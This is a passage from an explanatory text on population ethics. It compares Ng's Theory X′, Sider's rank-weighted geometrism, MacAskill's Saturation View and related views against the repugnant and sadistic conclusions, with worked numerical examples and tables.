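They then return to Parfit's ten billion people with a very high quality of life and ask how many people with 1 percent of that welfare would make a better population. On the total view, any number above one trillion is enough. It takes about 1.30 trillion on the calibrated version of Theory X′ and 1.13 trillion on a rank-weighted view calibrated the same way. Spears and Stefánsson conclude that anyone who finds the total view's implication repugnant should find these implications repugnant too.

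The argument has the same structure as the economist Matthew Rabin's result about risk. Rabin showed that someone who maximises expected utility and always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any amount. In both cases, a modest judgement about a small change determines the shape of a curve, which has surprising consequences for large changes.

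The result is less damaging for larger populations of excellent lives. If Parfit's ten billion people are at 100, a large enough population at any level above about 0.43 is better, but no population below that level is. If there are 25 billion people at 100, no number of people at 1 can be better. The calibrated view is nearly the same as the total view only for populations that are small compared with 2.3 trillion. But the population in Parfit's example is one of these, and that example led people to look for an alternative to the total view.

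A larger future population would bring the two views even closer. If each group in the table had ten times as many members, α would have to be about ten times as large. About 1.02 trillion people at the lower level would then be enough to outrank Parfit's ten billion.

A defender can resist the calibration by rejecting the judgement about the professor. Someone who already accepts that adding a life worth living can make things worse might say the same about a person with less than a quarter of the average welfare. But the professor has an excellent life by our standards, so the defender can no longer say that only adding poor lives makes things worse. Spears and Stefánsson mention another response, which is to cap how much one person's welfare can contribute. The splendid future lives would then count for less, and adding the professor would do less damage. But some enormous gains for people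 who are already very well off would add no value.

### Counting similar experiences instead of people

In a more recent proposal, the value of further welfare shrinks with the number of similar experiences instead of the number of people. The proposal appears in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill that grew out of joint work with Christian Tarsney. It starts from the judgement that a world with a wide range of excellent lives is better than one of the same size in which everyone lives the same excellent life. The total and average views can't capture this because they depend only on welfare levels.

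On the Saturation View, every possible type of experience has a place in a space where similar types lie close together. A good experience adds to the total at its own place and at places nearby, in proportion to its welfare. The value at each place rises with this total, but more and more slowly, and has an upper limit. Bad experiences have a separate total at each place, which works in the same way. A world's value is the sum of the positive values over the whole space minus the sum of the negative ones.

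In *The Saturation View*, a set of replies to comments on the draft, MacAskill explains that on this view a second copy of a life adds almost as much value as the first. This decrease matters only when there are very many similar experiences.

The proposal avoids some of Theory X′'s worst results because it does not use an average. Adding a good experience can never lower a world's value, and adding a bad one can never raise it, so adding people to hell can't be an improvement if they have only bad experiences. MacAskill avoids the repugnant conclusion by assuming that barely good experiences can affect only a small part of the space, which limits their total contribution to less than what better experiences can contribute.

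Ng's impossibility proof implies that the Saturation View must sometimes rank a perfectly equal population below an unequal one with less welfare. The equal population may contain so many barely good experiences that more welfare at that level adds almost no value. This is easier to accept if the better experiences really are more varied. But MacAskill says that the assumption about barely good experiences is motivated by its attractive results, such as avoiding the repugnant conclusion, and not by an independent idea of similarity. Without a separate reason to believe it, the assumption looks much like choosing *k* to get the answer we want.

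The ancient Egyptians could still affect the value of a new life, but only to the extent that their experiences resembled the new person's. MacAskill considers this dependence more limited than it is on other views that don't simply add up a value for each life. Tarsney and Thomas found that many such views behave like additive ones when the background population is large enough, so a more limited dependence would be an advantage.

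Very bad worlds are a harder problem. Because the disvalue of each kind of suffering has a limit, further suffering of the same kind matters less and less, even if its victims suffer as much as earlier victims did. MacAskill finds some of these implications hard to accept, but he thinks similar ones follow from any view on which a tiny chance of a sufficiently good outcome cannot outweigh the near-certainty of a terrible one.

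### Ng's preference for the total view

Ng himself recommends the total view, not Theory X′, for impartial comparisons concerning future generations, and he finds the repugnant conclusion compelling. Where our own interests are at stake, he thinks we may be partial and trade off the good of future people against our own. Parents could therefore decline to have many more children if having them would require great sacrifice, without having to believe that the larger population would be worse. Ng (1990) holds that this distinction between ideal morality and self-interest resolves the dilemma of whether to maximise average or total utility.

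The distinction may explain why we are reluctant to make large sacrifices for a bigger population, but not why many people still think Parfit's enormous population Z is worse than ten billion excellent lives when they would belong to neither population and have nothing to lose.

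## Sider's geometrism: weighting each life by its rank

James Hudson, who devised the simple version of the hermit case, concluded from it in 1987 that every compromise between the total and average views must face the same objections, because it has to behave like the average view once the population is large. To show that this doesn't follow, Sider constructed a compromise, geometrism, on which adding a person with a good life is always an improvement.

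Sider uses "compromise" to mean a variable-value view that stays close to total welfare when there are few people and follows average welfare when there are many. Ng's Theory X′ does this by discounting the number of people, while geometrism discounts each person's welfare separately, by an amount that depends on that person's rank.

### How geometrism works

We calculate a population's value in four steps:

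1. List everyone whose welfare is zero or higher, starting with the best-off.
2. List everyone whose welfare is below zero, starting with the worst-off.
3. In each list, multiply the first person's welfare by 1, the second person's by *k*, the third person's by *k*², and so on.
4. Add up both lists.

If *u*₁, *u*₂, … are the welfare levels in the first list and *v*₁, *v*₂, … those in the second, then

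value = (*u*₁ + *ku*₂ + *k*²*u*₃ + …) + (*v*₁ + *kv*₂ + *k*²*v*₃ + …)

As in Ng's formula, *k* lies between 0 and 1, and Sider thinks it is close to 1 in the most plausible versions. Suppose *k* is 0.9 and four people have welfare levels of 100, 50, −5 and −20. The good lives contribute 100 + 45 = 145 and the bad lives contribute −20 − 4.5 = −24.5, so the value is 120.5.

If *n* people all have the same positive welfare *u*, the value is *u*(1 + *k* + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹), the same as under Theory X′. As *n* grows, this value approaches *u*/(1 − *k*), so geometrism also avoids the repugnant conclusion. But adding more excellent lives to a population that already has many adds just as little value as it does under Theory X′.

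The two views give different values when people are not equally well off. Suppose two people have welfare levels of 100 and 50, for a value of 145, and a third person is added at 80. The new person ranks second and contributes 72. The person at 50 drops to third and contributes 40.5 instead of 45. The value rises to 212.5, because the 72 added is far more than the 4.5 lost.

Sider proved that this always happens. When someone with a good life joins the first list, everyone ranked above the newcomer keeps the same weight. Each place from the newcomer's down now belongs to someone at least as well off as its previous holder, and the list gains one more place at the end. The sum therefore rises by at least *k*ⁿ times the newcomer's welfare, where *n* is the number of people already in the list. By the same argument with the signs reversed, adding a life worse than nothing always lowers the value.

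The hermit therefore makes the world better if his life is worth living, regardless of how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Geometrism also avoids the sadistic conclusion, since adding bad lives always lowers the value of a population and adding good lives always raises it. But the increase from adding a good life may be tiny. With *k* at 0.9, a person with a welfare of 50 who ranks below a hundred others adds only about 0.0013.

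Applied to the three populations in Ng's impossibility proof, the formula gives these values:

| Population | Members | Value with *k* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 651.3 |
| A+ | the same 10 people at 100, and 9,990 people at 1 | 654.8 |
| Z | 10,000 people at 1.2 | 12.0 |

Geometrism accepts the step from A to A+ but rejects the step from A+ to Z. It agrees with the average view only for large populations in which people are about equally well off. For example, A+ has slightly lower average welfare than Z, but its value under geometrism is more than fifty times as high.

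### Small gains for the best-off

A two-person case shows how geometrism violates non-anti-egalitarianism. If *k* is 0.9, two people at welfare 100 have a value of 100 + 90 = 190. If one of them rises to 110 and the other falls to 89, the value is 110 + 80.1 = 190.1. Geometrism counts this as an improvement, although total welfare has fallen and the two people are no longer equal.

If one of two equally well-off people gains *x* and the other loses *z* but still has a good life, the value rises whenever *x* is greater than *kz*. Whatever *k* is, we can choose an *x* between *kz* and *z*. Arrhenius calls the result the Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion: for any perfectly equal population of at least two people with good lives, some unequal population of the same size with lower total welfare is better.

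Larger populations produce much worse results. Suppose a hundred people live at 50. One of them rises to 53, fifty fall to 1, and the other 49 stay where they are. Total welfare falls from 5,000 to 2,553. But the fifty who lose welfare occupy the last fifty places, whose weights add up to only about 0.051, so their losses of 49 each lower the value by about 2.5. The gain of 3 goes to the person in first place and counts in full, so geometrism ranks the second distribution higher.

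Setting *k* closer to 1 prevents this result for a hundred people, but not for a larger group. If *k* is 0.99 and 10,000 people are at 50, one person's gain of a quarter of a unit outweighs a drop from 50 to 1 for 9,000 others. Theory X′ never has this problem, because it agrees with the total view whenever the number of people is fixed. Geometrism can go wrong even in choices that don't affect who exists, such as how to share out a supply of medicine.

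Ng's proof shows that geometrism must violate non-anti-egalitarianism somewhere, but not that the violations must be this severe. However, Pivato (2018), in *Rank-additive population axiology*, found that changing the exact weights wouldn't remove the problem. Any view that weights welfare by rank in Sider's way, and avoids the repugnant conclusion because the weights for good lives have a finite sum, is anti-egalitarian among people with good lives. The weights can have a finite sum only if they shrink toward zero, and the smallest weights go to the worst-off people with good lives.

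Sider did not advocate geometrism. To refute Hudson's general claim, he needed only one compromise view that survived the hermit case. He rejected geometrism because of its extreme results about distributive justice and because of a new version of the hermit case, in which someone creates two hermits instead of one.

To see the second problem, suppose *k* is 0.9, there were ten ancient Egyptians, and we can create two hermits with welfare levels of either 60 and 20 or 70 and 5. If the Egyptians were all at 100, the hermits rank eleventh and twelfth. Their weights are then nearly equal, and the first pair adds more value, about 27.2 compared with 26.0. If the Egyptians were all at 50, one hermit ranks first and the other twelfth. The second pair then adds more value, about 71.6 compared with 66.3, and the Egyptians contribute the same amount either way. Under geometrism, the Egyptians' welfare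 can't make it wrong to create a single happy hermit when the only alternative is to do nothing, but it can still determine which hermits we should create.

### Suffering

Geometrism also gives less weight to each additional life of suffering. Arrhenius reports an objection by the philosopher Krister Bykvist, who imagines a world of many people, all equally miserable from illness and pain. Two more people are then added, one with a life as terrible as everyone else's and one with a life barely worth living. The terrible life comes at the end of a long list of bad lives and gets almost no weight, but the barely good life is the only one on the list of good lives and counts in full. Geometrism therefore implies that adding both people would make the world better.

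Suppose a hundred people live at −100 and *k* is 0.9. Adding another person at −100 lowers the value by only about 0.003, while adding a person at 1 raises it by 1. No number of additional people at −100 could lower the value by more than about 0.027, so a single life at 0.03 would outweigh all of them. This is much harder to defend than the view's treatment of happy people, because the trillionth victim of torture suffers as much as the first, whereas one can reasonably doubt that a world with billions of happy people needs more of them.

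In 2016, Parfit made this objection to every view on which the value of extra lives diminishes. He thought that additional suffering would never become less bad, however many people already suffered. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he had already rejected a limit on the badness of suffering as much less plausible than the repugnant conclusion. He compared a hell in which ten people suffer great agony for fifty years with one in which ten million people suffer equally great agony for fifty years minus a day. The second is surely far worse.

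If each life in the first hell has a value of −100 and each life in the second about −99.995, then under geometrism with *k* at 0.9 the two hells have values of about −651 and −999.95, which is the right ranking. But if the first hell contains a hundred people instead of ten, its value is −999.97. Geometrism then ranks it as worse than the hell with ten million victims, because each of the hundred suffers one day longer than each of the ten million.

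One can repair geometrism in the same way as Theory X′, by limiting only the value of good lives and adding up suffering in full. Pivato points out that views of this kind can easily weight the two lists differently, so that the trillionth life of terrible suffering makes the world as much worse as the first did. The repaired view still satisfies the mere addition principle and avoids the repugnant conclusion. It also gives the right answer in Bykvist's case, where adding people at −100 and 1 now lowers the value by 99.

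Parfit considered a view with this combination of limited good and unlimited bad. He first tried counting all intense suffering, even in excellent lives. This leads to what he called the Ridiculous Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives far better than ours would be worse than ten billion people with lives like ours, merely because each better life contains some intense suffering. We can avoid this by counting suffering only in lives that are not worth living. The repaired geometrism does this by using each person's welfare over a whole life.

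However, this version still implies what Parfit called the Absurd Conclusion. He imagined an enormous future population in which nearly everyone is much better off than people are today, but one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life worse than nothing. On the view he considered, the value of good lives has a separate limit in each period, so the outcome is very good if these people are spread over many centuries but very bad if the same people, with the same lives, all exist in one century.

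Suppose each group contains ten billion people at 100 and one person at −10, and *k* is 0.9. The good lives in a group have a value of almost exactly 1,000, so one group has a value of 990. The table compares Parfit's separate limits with the repaired geometrism, which has a single limit for all of history:

| Number of groups | Separate limits, each group in its own century | Separate limits, all groups in one century | Single limit for all of history |
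|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 990 | 990 |
| 100 | 99,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 198,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

A single limit makes timing irrelevant, which removes the absurdity Parfit described. But it leads to what Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, call Another Absurd Conclusion. If a population is very good, adding more groups exactly like it makes the outcome worse and eventually very bad. For example, it might be good that there is life on Earth but bad if there were also life on many other planets, even if people there were no worse off than people here.

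Setting *k* closer to 1 would only increase the number of groups needed. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for one life of misery may not mind the result for 200 groups, but would have to deny that a single group is good.

Parfit blamed the asymmetry between good and bad lives. He couldn't accept a limit on the badness of suffering, so he concluded that the value of good lives must have no limit either. His objection therefore applies to both versions of geometrism, because the original gives extra suffering too little weight and the repaired version allows a few bad lives to outweigh any number of good ones.

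### Ranking from the worst-off up

In *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, Asheim and Zuber (2014) avoid geometrism's bias toward the best-off by reversing the ranking. They put everyone in a single list, starting with the worst-off, so the lowest welfare gets the most weight. Before applying the weights, they subtract a reference level from each person's welfare and allow a further adjustment to the welfare scale, which we can ignore here. With the reference level at 0, an equal population has the same value as on geometrism, so their view also avoids the repugnant conclusion.

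The table compares the two views with Theory X′, with *k* at 0.9 and the first weight set to 1 throughout:

| Population | Geometrism | Asheim and Zuber | Theory X′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| 110, 89 | 190.1 | 188 | 189.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100, 1 | 100.9 | 91 | 95.95 |
| 100, 1, 1 | 101.71 | 82.9 | 92.14 |
| 100, −1 | 99 | 89 | 94.05 |

Asheim and Zuber's view ranks two people at 100 above one person at 110 and one at 89, as it should. But adding someone at 1 to a single person at 100 lowers the value from 100 to 91. The newcomer takes first place in the list and contributes 1, while the other person moves to second place and contributes 90 instead of 100. The view therefore violates the mere addition principle even when the reference level is 0. It also implies the sadistic conclusion, since adding one person at −1 is better than adding two people at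 1.

Asheim and Zuber show that their view avoids a more extreme result, the very sadistic conclusion that any population of terrible lives is better than some population of good lives. Their view also gives the right answer in Bykvist's case, because the barely good life now comes last in the list and gets even less weight than the new life in hell. But Parfit's objection still applies, because if a hundred people live at −100, adding another person at −100 again lowers the value by only about 0.003.

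The reversed ranking can also be extreme in the other direction. If fifty of the hundred people at 50 fall to 1 and one rises to 53, the value drops from about 500 to 12.5, even though total welfare falls by only about half. The 49 people still at 50 contribute less than 3 of that 12.5.

### The limit property

In *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022) proved a theorem that helps explain how geometrism avoids both the repugnant and sadistic conclusions. It covers any view on which the value of *n* people at the same welfare level is found by subtracting a fixed reference level from that level, then multiplying the result by a positive number that never falls as *n* grows. These include the total and average views, Theory X′, geometrism, and Asheim and Zuber's view.

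The theorem also requires the limit property, which concerns adding more and more people at a fixed welfare level to any group. The original group's welfare must eventually make almost no difference. If the fixed level is 10, then once enough people have been added, the resulting population must be at least as good as one of the same size with everyone at 9.9, and no better than one with everyone at 10.1. The same must hold for any other margin, however small.

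Bossert and colleagues proved that any such view with the limit property implies the sadistic conclusion if it avoids the repugnant conclusion. When the reference level is zero, the argument starts, roughly, with a very large population at 100. If we add one person at −1, the result is about as good as if everyone were slightly below 100. If we instead add an enormous number of people at 1, the result is about as good as if everyone were slightly above 1. A view that avoids the repugnant conclusion must limit how much value extra people can add, so the larger population can't make up for its lower welfare. It is therefore better to add the one person at −1 than the many people at 1.

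They also proved that any view meeting these conditions violates the mere addition principle. The theorem applies well beyond averages, for example to a view that multiplies the median person's welfare by a dampening function with an upper limit.

Geometrism avoids the theorem because it doesn't have the limit property. Suppose one person is at 100, *k* is 0.9, and we add more and more people at 10. The value approaches 100 + 90 = 190. If everyone were at 11, the value could never exceed 110. The limit property requires the population with everyone at 11 to be at least as good once enough people exist, but on geometrism it is always worse, because the best-off person has at least a tenth of the total weight however many people we add. The same weighting means that, on geometrism, small gains for the best-off can outweigh large losses for everyone else.

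Asheim and Zuber's view also lacks the limit property but still implies the sadistic conclusion, so lacking the property is not enough to avoid that conclusion. Their view lacks it because the worst-off person still matters however many better-off people there are. With the reference level at 0, for example, one person at 0 and any number of people at 10 have a value below 90, while a large population at 9.5 has a value close to 95.

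Bossert and colleagues mention that ranking all populations by the welfare of their worst-off member also avoids both conclusions. Adding good lives can then never be worse than adding bad ones. But a population of a billion people at welfare 100 and one person at 1 would have a value of 1, so a single person at 2 would be better.
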